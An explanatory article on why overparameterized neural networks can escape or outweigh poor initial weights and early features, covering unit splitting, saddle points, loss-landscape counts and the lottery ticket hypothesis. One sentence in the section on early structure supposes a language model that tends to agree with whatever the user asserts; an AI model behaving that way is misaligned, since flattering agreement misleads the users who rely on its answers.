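# Overparameterization and the unlearning of bad early structure in neural networks

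## What is early structure, and what would it mean to unlearn it?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the function's outputs match a set of examples. The networks that perform best usually have far more weights than the task seems to need. Researchers call these networks overparameterized, and they still disagree about why the extra weights make training easier. One hypothesis is that the random starting weights, and the first patterns a network learns, can be poorly suited to the task. A very wide network may do well partly because it has enough spare units to correct, replace or outweigh them. Testing this idea requires some terms, most of which can be explained using a very small network.

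### A network with two layers

Suppose the input x is a list of d numbers, for instance the brightness of each pixel in an image. A network with one layer of m hidden units and one output computes

f(x) = Σ a_j σ(w_j·x), with j running from 1 to m.

Unit j has d incoming weights, w_j, and one outgoing weight, a_j. The product w_j·x is large when the input points in the same direction as w_j, so w_j determines which property of the input the unit responds to, called the unit's feature. The function σ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The outgoing weight a_j sets how much the unit adds to or subtracts from the output. The layer has width m, so the network has m(d + 1) weights. Deeper networks feed the outputs of one such layer into the next.

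The loss measures how wrong the outputs are. For an example with correct answer y, a common choice is ½(f(x) − y)², and the training loss is the average over all examples. One can picture it as a surface over all possible weight settings, the loss landscape, where lower is better. Gradient descent computes the slope of this surface and moves every weight a little way downhill. Its usual variant, stochastic gradient descent or SGD, works from one example or a small batch at a time. With step size η, also called the learning rate, one example changes the two-layer network like this:

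a_j ← a_j − η (f(x) − y) σ(w_j·x)

w_j ← w_j − η (f(x) − y) a_j x if w_j·x > 0, and no change otherwise.

Each example's contribution to a weight change is proportional to its error f(x) − y, so once the network fits an example, that example stops changing any weight, whether the features behind the fit are good or bad. A unit with a tiny outgoing weight a_j changes its feature slowly. A unit for which w_j·x is negative on every example never changes.

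### Two meanings of "overparameterized"

Under the most familiar definition, a network is overparameterized when it has more weights than training examples. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) lists this among several definitions and notes a weakness in counting parameters, since a stack of purely linear layers can have many more parameters than a single linear layer yet represent the same functions.

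Another definition compares the network with the function it has to learn. It suits experiments in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" network. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) calls a student with more hidden units than its teacher "over-realizable".

The two definitions can classify the same network differently. If the target is θ·x, a linear function of ten inputs, two units can represent it exactly because σ(t) − σ(−t) = t. A four-unit network then has twice the width it needs, but it has only 44 weights, far fewer than the number of data points if it is trained on 1,000 examples. If the target is instead a sum of 50 units pointing in unrelated directions, a 20-unit network trained on 100 examples has more weights (220) than data points but is too narrow to represent the target. Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026),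 in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, likewise treat sufficient width and having more parameters than data points as independent thresholds, and a growing network may cross either one first.

The hypothesis about early structure concerns spare units, so the relevant sense of overparameterization is having more width than the target needs. For photographs or text, nobody knows how much width that is, so experimenters use relative width instead. For example, Duzgun, Jelassi and Li (2024), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Features?*, narrow every layer of a large network by the same factor and compare the narrower networks with the original.

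Spare units also make the features a network ends up with depend on where training began and how it proceeded. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) studies the two-layer network above, up to a constant factor, on a linear target. At width two, an exact fit requires one unit to point along θ and the other along −θ. From width four upward, infinitely many exact fits have units pointing elsewhere. For example, if the target is x₁, the first of two inputs, one pair of units can compute ½(x₁ + x₂) and another pair ½(x₁ − x₂). These sum to x₁, although none of the four units points along x₁. The loss is zero at all of these solutions, so SGD started at any of them never moves.

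### What counts as early structure

The most literal candidate for early structure is the set of random initial weights. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured how much a trained network still depends on them. They trained ResNets, a standard family of image classifiers, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labeled photographs, and varied the scale of the initial weights while holding the rest of the training recipe fixed. Under plain SGD with a low learning rate, the networks fit more than 99.5% of the training images at every scale but still depended on their initial weights. Their accuracy on new images differed by 26.5 percentage points between the best scale and the worst, and training for 5,000 passes through the data barely changed that gap. The gap was about 4 points with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight,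 and it disappeared with a well-tuned SGD recipe.

Even this result covers only one property of the initial weights, their scale. Tsikouras and colleagues prove that when their two-layer network starts from small enough weights, every unit turns to point almost exactly along θ or −θ, so the initial directions disappear. But the relative contributions of units that point the same way still depend on the starting weights. Each unit's contribution is roughly proportional to (|a_j| + s_j θ·w_j)², computed from those weights, where s_j is +1 or −1, matching the sign of a_j. Units that began slightly larger or better aligned therefore end up contributing more.

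By contrast, features learned in the first steps come from the data. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, 2020) followed a small ResNet through its first 4,000 steps on CIFAR-10, which covered 10 of the 160 passes through the data. In the first few steps, the gradients were very large and many weights changed sign. Performance then improved quickly until about step 500. Accuracy was 55% after 400 steps, compared with 91.5% at the end of training. Progress slowed after step 500, and accuracy approached 80% by step 2,000.

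To find out whether these early changes mattered, Frankle and colleagues trained the network to the end, deleted the 20% of weights with the smallest magnitudes, reset the remaining weights to their values at an earlier step, and repeated the cycle. The pruned network could match the original's accuracy with only 16.8% of its weights when they were reset to step 500 or later, but not when they were reset to step 0. Resetting to points beyond step 2,000 helped essentially no further. Shuffling the step-500 weights within each layer removed the benefit, so the first 500 steps had produced a specific arrangement of weights, not just a better distribution of values. The network could reach a useful arrangement without the true labels, since forty passes through the data spent predicting how far each image had been rotated worked about as well as 1.25 passes of ordinary training. Training on random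 labels never helped and eventually did harm. Early features helped in these experiments, and bad early structure is a special case that an experimenter has to demonstrate or deliberately create.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, have since timed the sensitive period more precisely. They made two copies of a network, changed as little as one weight in one copy, and trained both on the same data in the same order. When they made the change at the very start, the copies reached separate solutions, with higher loss on the straight line between them. Changes made only 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. A wider, shallower network was the most stable of the settings they compared, but its copies also diverged when the change came at the start. This suggests that width may make training more stable, but it doesn't show that width helps a network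 unlearn bad early structure, because a stable network could also keep that structure.

Finally, a network can learn whole behaviors early in a long training run. Developers train a language model first on a large body of general text (pretraining) and then in shorter stages that shape how it responds (post-training). A tendency to agree with whatever the user asserts would be early structure in this sense if it came from pretraining, even though it formed long after step 2,000.

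Evidence about unlearning initial weights, early features or behaviors does not automatically apply to the other two. Random initial weights contain no information about the data, so the loss does not favor keeping them. Early features formed because they lowered the loss, and removing one raises the loss until other units replace its function. A behavior typically depends on many features in several layers, and later training may include few examples that elicit it. If no examples do, the behavior produces no error for training to correct. A tuned training recipe that removes all dependence on the scale of the initial weights is therefore weak evidence about whether language models can unlearn behaviors.

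### Erasing, outweighing and never depending

"Unlearning" is ambiguous as well. Imagine a network that reads chest X-rays, and one unit in it that responds to a mark left by a particular hospital's scanner. The mark predicts disease in the training data but not in general, which makes it a spurious feature, or shortcut. Take an X-ray on which the mark misleads. The margin, meaning how strongly the network favors the correct label, could reach +1 by any of these routes:

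- Training erases the feature. The unit once contributed −2, but its outgoing weight has shrunk to zero or its incoming weights have turned elsewhere, and the other units supply +1.
- Training outweighs the feature. The unit still contributes −2, and the other units supply +3.
- The network never depended on the feature. The unit's contribution was close to zero throughout, and the other units supply +1.

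We can tell these cases apart by ablation but not by accuracy. For ablation, we save copies of the network during training, delete parts of each copy, and see how the outputs change.

| | Delete the bad feature from an early copy | Delete it from the final copy | Delete the other units from the final copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | Output changes | No change | Margin falls to 0 |
| Outweighed | Output changes | Margin rises to +3 | Margin falls to −2; the wrong answer returns |
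| Never depended on | No change | No change | Margin falls to about 0 |

In a real network a feature rarely sits in a single unit, so the deletion is messier, and other units may partly compensate for it. The early copy is still indispensable, because comparing finished networks from different starts, as Das and colleagues do, can show that a dependence is absent at the end but not whether it was ever there. Detecting a leftover also doesn't show whether the model's answers rely on it. For example, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, found that untrained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, already favor particular outputs depending on their random seed. A weak correlation with these preferences survives training and is strong enough to identify which initialization a model came from.

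Each route has some support. *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2026) analyzes a literal case of erasure, in which an extremely wide two-layer network gradually loses features it had learned. The incoming weights align quickly, the outgoing weights drift slowly, and the direction of the drift determines whether the features fade. This mechanism might remove useful features as readily as spurious ones.

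Other work supports the view that wide networks have less to unlearn. Safran and Shamir (2015), in *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks*, divided the space of weights into basins, regions in which every local minimum reaches the region's lowest loss. They proved that, under several conditions on the data, larger networks are more likely to start in a basin with a low minimum loss. In one construction, a single unit almost always starts in a bad basin, but a number of units proportional to the logarithm of the input dimension is enough to start in an optimal one. The result is purely geometric and does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches the minimum. Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, also prove that extra width puts more good solutions near typical starting points. Separately,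 they report that width makes available solutions around which the loss curves more evenly in different directions, which makes descent easier even when there is nothing to unlearn.

### The hypothesis

The strongest defensible version of the hypothesis is that, for a fixed task, dataset and training recipe, making a network wider than the target requires increases the chance that its outputs will stop depending on poor initial weights or poor early features that it came to rely on during training. The hypothesis also holds that this effect accounts for part of the benefit of width. Good initial weights and easier optimization may account for some of the rest. Claims about early behaviors in language models need their own evidence, as does any claim that the bad structure is gone rather than merely outweighed.

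Several observations would count against it:

- Someone plants the same bad structure in a narrow and a wide network, trains both identically, and the wide one recovers no more often.
- Deleting the bad structure from early copies of successful wide networks changes nothing, which would mean that they never depended on it.
- Wide networks reach a lower training loss but rely on spurious features at the end as much as narrow ones do, or more.
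- Wide networks succeed while their initial features stay almost fixed, a regime known as lazy training, and do so without outweighing any bad feature they had relied on.
- The optimizer and its settings account for the recovery at any width. The results of Das and colleagues make this a serious possibility, since they removed a 26.5-point dependence without widening the network at all.
- Many narrow networks, trained separately and joined together, do as well as one wide network. Width would then look like a larger number of attempts, with no need for units to correct one another.

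Some existing evidence on the last point leans toward the hypothesis. Duzgun and colleagues joined enough narrow networks to match a wide one in size and trained a simple classifier on their combined features. It was less accurate than a classifier trained on the wide network's features. They also found that sufficiently narrow networks learn some features the wide network does not capture. They did not track whether the wide network had ever relied on something bad and then stopped.

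## How does extra width let training leave a bad configuration?

Gradient descent stops where the loss has zero slope in every direction. Such a point is a local minimum if no nearby weight setting has a lower loss. It is a saddle point if the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, as the ground does at a mountain pass. Training usually escapes saddle points because it rarely lands exactly on one, and any small displacement along a falling direction grows with each step. It can get stuck at a local minimum, which has no falling direction, even when far better solutions exist elsewhere.

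Poor early structure can therefore become permanent at a bad local minimum, where the units have settled on features that fit the data badly and every small change makes the fit worse. Martinelli and colleagues (2026) argue that width helps because adding units turns such minima into saddle points. They call the new directions in which the loss decreases "escape dimensions". Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari published the short calculation behind this in 2000.

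### Splitting a unit in two

Take the two-layer network f(x) = Σ a_j σ(w_j·x), but replace the ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus, log(1 + eᵗ), which rounds off the ReLU's corner. Write e = f(x) − y for the error on an example and ⟨ ⟩ for the average over all training examples. Suppose the network sits at a local minimum with some error left, and pick one unit with incoming weights w and a nonzero outgoing weight a. Zero slope means, for this unit,

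⟨e σ(w·x)⟩ = 0 and a⟨e σ′(w·x) x⟩ = 0.

We can now replace the unit with two copies that keep the incoming weights w and have outgoing weights γa and (1 − γ)a, for any number γ. Together the copies still contribute aσ(w·x), so the network computes the same function and makes the same errors. The slope with respect to either outgoing weight is still ⟨e σ(w·x)⟩, which is zero. The slopes with respect to the two copies' incoming weights are the second expression above multiplied by γ and by 1 − γ, so they are also zero. In the wider network, the single minimum has therefore become a line of stationary points (points of zero slope), one for each value of γ, all with the same loss.

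To see which of these are minima, pull the copies apart. Move the first to w + (1 − γ)u and the second to w − γu, so that they differ by u while their weighted average stays at w. Expanding σ to second order, the terms proportional to u cancel and the combined output becomes

aσ(w·x) + ½ γ(1 − γ) a σ″(w·x)(u·x)².

The factor γ(1 − γ) comes from adding γ(1 − γ)² for the first copy to (1 − γ)γ² for the second. A small change Δ in the output changes the loss ½⟨e²⟩ by ⟨eΔ⟩ + ½⟨Δ²⟩, and here the second part is of fourth order in u and thus negligible. So

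change in loss ≈ ½ γ(1 − γ) uᵀHu, where uᵀHu = a⟨e σ″(w·x)(u·x)²⟩.

The matrix H has one row and one column per input. Ding, Li and Sun call it the "inner Hessian" in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026).

For softplus, σ″ is a bump centered on the unit's threshold, where w·x = 0. When γ lies between 0 and 1, both copies have the same sign as the original, and if a is positive, pulling them apart adds a little output near the threshold. When γ lies outside that range, the copies have opposite signs, and pulling them apart subtracts output there instead. Adding output helps if the stuck network's output is too low near the threshold, and subtracting helps if it is too high.

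### When the old minimum survives

Whether the loss can fall thus depends on γ and on the sign of uᵀHu. Ding and colleagues work out every combination for a local minimum with nonzero loss:

| | γ between 0 and 1 | γ below 0 or above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| uᵀHu positive for every u | Local minimum | Saddle |
| uᵀHu negative for every u | Saddle | Local minimum |
| Positive for some u, negative for others | Saddle | Saddle |

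The calculation above covers only one kind of movement, so the two entries marked "local minimum" need more proof. Any small movement of the two copies combines a shared shift with a separation. The shared shift is equivalent to moving the original unit, which could not lower the loss because the narrow network was at a minimum. The sign of γ(1 − γ)uᵀHu then shows that the separation cannot lower the loss either.

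At γ = 0 or γ = 1 the second-order change vanishes, but the point is still a saddle in all three rows. One copy has no outgoing weight there, so its incoming weights can change without affecting the output. After a small change in those weights, ⟨e σ(w·x)⟩ is no longer zero for that copy, so giving it a small outgoing weight of the right sign lowers the loss.

Networks with several outputs, such as a ten-class classifier, have still more ways to leave a bad configuration. Each unit has one outgoing weight per output, and zero slope requires only that the terms ⟨e σ′(w·x) x⟩ for the different outputs, weighted by those outgoing weights, sum to zero. If the individual terms are not zero, shifting outgoing weight from one copy to the other as they separate can lower the loss, even where separation alone would raise it. Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019) prove in *Semi-flat minima and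 saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* that in this case every split with nonzero shares is a saddle.

Stable stretches do trap training in very small networks. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained networks of one to five units on a function of two inputs. The networks had a single output and no biases, the adjustable constants that shift each unit's threshold. Between 10% and 30% of random starts ended with duplicated units and exactly the same loss as a narrower network. Adding biases removed almost all of the stable stretches.

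Ding and colleagues also prove that splitting a unit at a saddle point produces only saddle points, so adding units this way does not remove an existing way out. In ReLU networks, Fukumizu and colleagues find that copying a working unit at a minimum gives a saddle point under mild conditions, whereas adding units that are inactive on every example leaves the point a minimum. These inactive units receive no gradient, so they give training no new way to leave.

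### A stuck student and its wider copy

Martinelli and colleagues (2026) show the mechanism in a network small enough to draw. The teacher network has two inputs and four softplus units with outgoing weights ½, 1, 1 and −3/2. A student with three units, trained to imitate the teacher, converges to a local minimum with a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁴. The student's three incoming weight vectors visibly fail to match the teacher's four.

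The researchers then returned to the same starting weights and split the student's third unit into two copies before training. Each copy got almost exactly half of the unit's outgoing weight, with a difference as small as 10⁻¹⁵. At first the two copies moved together, and the four-unit student followed nearly the same path as the three-unit one, slowing at about the loss where the smaller student had stopped. Then the difference between the copies grew, they turned in different directions, and all four units converged to the teacher's weights. This is erasure in the sense used for the X-ray example, because one unit had served as a compromise between features and by the end no unit had the compromise direction.

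The example has a weakness as evidence for overparameterization, though, because neither student had more units than it needed to represent the teacher. Three units cannot represent the teacher and four can, so the fourth unit added missing capacity as well as a way out of the bad configuration.

A second run is closer to the hypothesis. A four-unit student got stuck even though it had enough units for a perfect fit. Splitting one of its units gave it a fifth, which the task did not require. The wider student escaped to a lower loss but stopped at another local minimum. Martinelli and colleagues note that nobody can tell in advance how many extra units a network needs to reach a perfect fit.

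The minimum that the wide student reaches after the saddle also depends on how it approaches the saddle. Splitting a unit halves each copy's outgoing weight. The gradients of the copy's incoming weights are proportional to that outgoing weight, so the incoming weights learn half as fast. When the researchers corrected for this by raising the copies' learning rate, the narrow and wide students moved identically up to the saddle, and the wide one then escaped to a different minimum than before.

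### Counting the saddles

A way out of one minimum doesn't establish that wide networks usually succeed. A wide network inherits stationary points from every narrower network, so extra width could add many saddles to the loss landscape. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) compares how fast the number of these saddles and the number of perfect solutions grow as width increases.

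Suppose a task needs at least r* units for zero loss, and the network has m. A stationary point of a narrower network with r units reappears whenever each of the m units copies one of the r, with every one of the r copied at least once. The number of ways to do this is

G(r, m) = Σ (−1)^(r−i) C(r, i) iᵐ, with i running from 1 to r,

where C(r, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from r. Each way corresponds to a flat family of stationary points, because the copies can share their outgoing weight in many proportions.

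Perfect solutions can use spare units in another way. A group of units can share any incoming weights at all if their outgoing weights add up to zero. Such a group contributes nothing to the output, and it leaves the slope at zero because the error e is zero on every example. At a saddle with some error left, a unit with arbitrary incoming weights would generally produce a slope. This extra freedom makes the zero-loss families multiply faster:

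T(r*, m) = G(r*, m) + Σ C(m, u) G(r*, m − u) B(u), with u running from 1 to m − r*,

where B(u) is the number of ways to sort u spare units into groups.

For a task that needs ten units, and assuming one stationary point for each narrower width, the formulas give about 27 saddle families per zero-loss family at width 10. The two counts are nearly equal at width 13, and at width 15 zero-loss families outnumber saddle families by almost four to one. The crossover width depends on the size of the task. Martinelli and colleagues (2026), applying the same formulas, place it at roughly 1.5 times the minimal width. Şimşek and colleagues also prove that the ratio of saddles to zero-loss solutions falls toward zero as width grows, provided that narrower networks do not have too many distinct stationary points.

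Experiments broadly agree that extra width helps training reach low loss. Şimşek and colleagues used a four-unit teacher and 50 random starts, and found that five-unit students reached zero loss only some of the time, while 45-unit students did so consistently. Martinelli and colleagues (2026) used a 30-unit teacher trained to classify the handwritten digits in MNIST. Students only slightly wider than the teacher fell into a small low-loss group and a larger high-loss group. As width increased, the low-loss group grew and losses in the high-loss group gradually fell.

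The count is still a weak basis for predicting success. It assumes that the perfect solution at minimal width is unique apart from reordering the units, and it includes only stationary points that come from copying. More importantly, training may rarely reach a family of points even if the family contains many of them. Martinelli and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of reaching a solution also depends on the size of the region that leads to it, which the formulas leave out.

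A network can fit its target perfectly and still keep features it doesn't need. In one experiment by Şimşek and colleagues, all 50 students with ten units learned a four-unit teacher perfectly, and each of their 500 units either copied a teacher unit or belonged to a group that canceled out. Of the units that contributed nothing, 34 had no outgoing weight and 54 were in pairs with identical incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights. A paired unit still responds to its feature, and deleting only its partner would bring that feature back into the output.

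### The first saddle

Training can also begin near a saddle, because the point where every weight is zero is a saddle and very small initial weights lie close to it. The loss barely changes until the weights have grown along a direction that lowers it. Often the loss then drops quickly, levels off as the weights approach another saddle, and drops again, a pattern that researchers call saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

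Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, studied the first of these exits. Each possible direction has a speed, which determines how fast the weights grow along it. In their test case, eight points lie evenly spaced on a circle, with targets that alternate between +1 and −1. If every layer has rank one, the three-layer network acts like a single unit, and the highest possible speed is √2 − 1, about 0.414. A faster direction, with speed 0.5, uses four first-layer units that point up, down, left and right. The second layer adds the outputs of one opposite pair and subtracts those of the other, so the network responds to only two of the eight points.

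When Bantzis and colleagues ran gradient descent from many random starts, wider networks more often beat 0.414. They suggest that with more units, some are more likely to start near the best direction and then outgrow the rest. If so, width improved the first feature the network learned, which left less to unlearn later, but it didn't help the network unlearn a bad feature. The experiment was also narrow, because it used an approximation to the loss that holds only near zero weights and kept the total size of the weights fixed. In the worst case, they note, finding the best direction might take a number of units that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

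### Slow exits

Training can take a long time to leave a bad configuration even when an escape direction exists. Suppose the loss curves downward along that direction with strength λ. Each gradient step of size η multiplies a small displacement by about 1 + ηλ, so growing from s to order one takes roughly ln(1/s)/(ηλ) steps. The number of steps grows only logarithmically as the starting displacement shrinks, but a direction with a tenth of the curvature takes ten times as long. Exact copies would never separate, because they receive identical gradients. However, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) saw training escape from a perfectly even split, which they attribute to rounding errors.

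Near the lines of saddles there are also long regions that are almost flat. Martinelli and colleagues (2025) call them "channels to infinity". Two units' incoming weights draw together while their outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions, which corresponds to γ running off to infinity. The difference between two nearly identical units, multiplied by a huge number, approximates a derivative. In the limit the pair computes

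cσ(w·x) + (v·x)σ′(w·x),

where c is a number and v is a list of weights, one per input. The second term is a linear function of the input that σ′ switches on and off, a component known as a gated linear unit. The loss keeps falling along the channel, but ever more slowly, while the curvature in other directions rises until ordinary step sizes can go no further. A training run that stops there appears to have found a flat local minimum.

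Training had a substantial probability of ending in such a channel on every dataset the researchers tried, and rougher target functions had more channels. Ending there isn't necessarily a failure, since the losses were similar to those at ordinary minima and the pair had gained a function that neither unit could compute alone.

### Bad minima in very wide networks

No amount of width removes every bad local minimum. According to a classical theorem, a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units (smooth, S-shaped functions) and at least as many units as training examples has none. Ding, Li and Sun (2019) disproved this in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*. For most smooth activation functions and almost any input data, given enough examples relative to the input dimension, they constructed target outputs for which a bad local minimum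 exists at every width and depth, as long as the last hidden layer has at least two units. Randomly chosen targets would almost never have this property. But for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, one-dimensional input and at least five examples, they found bad minima for a range of targets wide enough for a random choice to fall within it. They add that this does not make wide networks hard to train, but it does mean that an absence of bad minima cannot explain why they train well.

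Li, Ding and Sun (2020) point to a better reason in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks*. They distinguish a local minimum from a basin, which is a low region with higher ground on every side. They prove that a network whose last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples has no bad basins. With one unit fewer, they can construct data for which a bad basin exists. In the wide network, any bad minimum lies on flat ground, and after an arbitrarily small push, a path descends continuously to the lowest loss. The proof doesn't show that gradient descent will follow this path.

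In this proof, the network can leave its bad configuration because it can build a perfect fit from whatever features it already has. Consider a network with n examples and at least n hidden units. Each unit produces a list of n outputs, one per example, and after a tiny random change to the weights, these lists will typically include n linearly independent ones. A weighted sum of the lists can then match any targets exactly, so changing the outgoing weights alone can bring the loss to zero while the features stay almost the same.

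Width can lower the loss at local minima well before that threshold. *Effect of Depth and Width on Local Minima in Deep Learning* (Kawaguchi, Huang and Kaelbling, 2018) derives a formula in which each additional unit can reduce the loss further, and illustrates it with random inputs and targets. With m ReLU units, d inputs and n examples, where n is much larger than md, the loss at a local minimum is about (1 − md/n) times the loss of a network that always outputs zero. This assumes that the pattern of active units is fixed and sufficiently varied. Because the targets are random, all of the improvement comes from memorization.

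A network can thus reach a low training loss with good features, poor features or memorized noise, and Martinelli and colleagues (2026) explicitly limit their theory to whether networks can be trained, not how well they generalize. The splitting formula reflects this limit, because H is an average weighted by the training errors. Suppose the scanner mark in the X-ray example predicts disease perfectly in the training data, and a network fits every image by relying on it. All the errors are then zero, so H is zero, and splitting the unit that detects the mark creates no direction in which the loss falls.

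## Do large networks succeed because they contain well-initialized subnetworks?

Unit splitting explains how a wide network can leave a bad configuration. A popular rival explanation is that the network doesn't need to leave one, because it may already contain a subnetwork that starts well. A subnetwork is the smaller network you get by keeping some of the weights and ignoring the rest. A wide network contains an enormous number of them, each with its own random starting weights, so width makes a good start more likely, just as buying more tickets makes winning a lottery more likely. Training could then develop the well-initialized subnetwork and let the others fade. On this view, a wide network has little to unlearn because its bad initial weights never matter.

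### How to find a winning ticket

The lottery metaphor comes from work on pruning, which means deleting weights from a trained network. Pruning can often remove more than 90% of the weights without reducing accuracy. But researchers who gave the remaining sparse network new random weights and trained it again usually got a worse result. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tried going back to the old random weights instead:

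1. Give a network random initial weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the weights with the smallest magnitudes, for instance the smallest 20% in each layer. The resulting pattern of kept and deleted connections is called the mask.
4. Reset each surviving weight to its saved initial value and train the sparse network from there.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 is called iterative magnitude pruning. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, about 21% are left after seven rounds and about 3.5% after fifteen. Iterative pruning finds smaller trainable networks than pruning in a single round, but each round requires a full training run.

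One of Frankle and Carbin's networks had 266,000 weights and classified MNIST digits. With 21% of its weights, the sparse version reached its lowest loss on held-out images 38% sooner than the full network. With 13.5%, it was about 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the full network. The advantage disappeared only when 3.6% of the weights were left. Frankle and Carbin then kept the same connections but gave them new random starting weights. At 21%, this network took 2.5 times as long to reach its lowest loss as the sparse network with the original starting weights, and was half a percentage point less accurate. The sparse network's advantage therefore depends on its starting weights as well as on which connections are kept.

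Frankle and Carbin hypothesized that a randomly initialized network contains a winning ticket, a sparse subnetwork that can be trained alone from its original initial weights and match the full network's accuracy in no more training steps. Their experiments test this directly. They also conjectured that SGD "seeks out and trains a subset of well-initialized weights", and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidate subnetworks, but they described this conjecture as untested.

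The hypothesis and the conjecture are easy to confuse. The hypothesis is about what a subnetwork does after the rest of the network is removed, and the conjecture is about what it does while the rest trains alongside it. Martinelli and colleagues (2026) collected more than 30 quotations from papers, blog posts and lecture slides that explain the success of large networks by the number of tickets they contain. Some of these present the conjecture as an established result.

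### Tickets from a little later in training

The hypothesis needed amending for deeper networks. Frankle and Carbin could not find winning tickets in two image classifiers, a 20-layer ResNet and VGG-19, at the learning rates normally used to train them. They had to lower the rate or raise it gradually from zero at the start of training, and the gradual increase did not help for the ResNet at its usual rate. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis at Scale* also reports that iterative magnitude pruning fails on deeper networks.

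The usual remedy is rewinding, which resets the surviving weights to their values from an early step of training instead of their initial values. For the small ResNet described earlier, this could be step 500. Frankle's thesis, also titled *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, therefore makes the weaker claim that typical image networks contain trainable subnetworks "from an early point in training".

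This amendment weakens the lottery explanation considerably. By step 500, every weight in the full network has influenced the errors used to update the surviving weights. A subnetwork that becomes trainable only at that point got its good start from the full network's early training rather than from its random initialization.

Two other observations from Frankle and Carbin limit how much lucky initialization can explain. The weights in a winning ticket move further during training than other weights do, so the ticket doesn't succeed because its weights start close to their final values. And a VGG-19 with up to 80% of its weights deleted trains well even from freshly drawn weights, as earlier researchers had found. The original values mattered only at greater sparsity. This could be because a network at the lower sparsities still contains many tickets, or because its spare weights let training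 repair a poor start.

### Adding a unit to a winning start

If training just picks out a good subnetwork, a network that contains one should succeed whatever its other weights are. Martinelli and colleagues tested this with a teacher network with two inputs and four ReLU units. They trained 100 four-unit student networks from random starting weights, and seven reached essentially zero loss. The starting weights of those seven served as the winning tickets. They then made 30 versions of each ticket, each with one extra unit with random weights, and trained all five units together.

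About 65% of these runs succeeded, compared with 7% of random four-unit starts, so a good start does carry over to a larger network. But about a third of the enlarged networks failed, even though all of them contained a subnetwork known to succeed alone.

One extra unit can do this because every weight update depends on the error f(x) − y, which depends on the output of every unit. Suppose the target for some input is 1 and the ticket's four units together output 0.4. Trained alone, they would increase their output. If the added unit contributes 0.9, the network outputs 1.3, and training pushes the same four units to decrease their output instead. For the run to succeed, the ticket has to reach its solution and the extra unit has to become harmless, for instance by shrinking its contribution to zero or by taking over part of what another unit computes.

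Martinelli and colleagues also tried this on a larger network, a six-layer convolutional classifier for CIFAR-10. They took winning tickets, restored a random fraction of the deleted connections, and chose starting weights for those connections to do as much damage as possible. These weights made the ticket's first gradient point as nearly as possible in the opposite direction from the one it would have had alone. After normal training, the enlarged networks were less accurate than the tickets at nearly every level of sparsity. The exception was the sparsest tickets, where the extra capacity seems to have outweighed the harm from the starting weights.

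When the restored connections had ordinary random values, however, the enlarged networks did as well as the tickets or better. The researchers correctly reply that a single counterexample refutes a general claim of sufficiency, but nobody initializes a real network adversarially. The random version is a more informative test of why ordinary wide networks train well, and it gives no sign that the surrounding weights usually spoil a good initialization. The failures with random surrounding weights occurred in a network where one added unit made up a fifth of the whole.

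### Counting tickets

The lottery explanation also implies an upper bound on how often a network fails. Suppose a task needs four units and a random four-unit network fails with probability p. A network with m units contains C(m, 4) four-unit subnetworks, which is 5, 15 and 35 for m = 5, 6 and 7. If these subnetworks failed independently, and one success were enough, the whole network would fail with probability at most p^C(m, 4).

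Martinelli and colleagues measured the failure rate by training 4,000 students at each width from four to seven units. Failures became rarer with width, but far more slowly than predicted, mainly because the subnetworks' chances of success aren't independent. Any two four-unit subnetworks of a five-unit network share at least three units, with the same weights, and even subnetworks with no units in common affect each other through the error.

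They then tried two more modest ways of counting. One counts only subnetworks that share no units, so that doubling the width doubles the number of tickets. The other treats each unit as a ticket and requires four of them to win. To see how different these predictions are, suppose that half of all four-unit networks fail:

| Units in the network | Failures if every four-unit subnetwork is a ticket | Failures if only separate subnetworks count | Failures if each unit is a ticket |
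|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 3% | 42% | 18% |
| 6 | 0.003% | 35% | 6% |
| 7 | about 1 in 34 billion | 30% | 1.5% |

When the researchers used the failure rate they had measured at width four to make predictions, their results for wider networks fell between the predictions from the two modest counts. The range of widths is too small to show which prediction is closer, or even whether the failure rate falls exponentially with width. But the results are enough to reject the combinatorial version, in which the astronomical number of subnetworks makes success nearly certain. Martinelli and colleagues leave open whether the metaphor could hold under some other definition of a ticket.

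### Many narrow networks or one wide one

If width helped only by giving a network more chances to contain a well-initialized subnetwork, narrow networks trained separately and then joined should do as well as one wide network. In the experiments by Duzgun and colleagues mentioned earlier, the joined networks did worse, even though it took 254 of them, each one-sixteenth the width of a ResNet-18, to match its parameter count.

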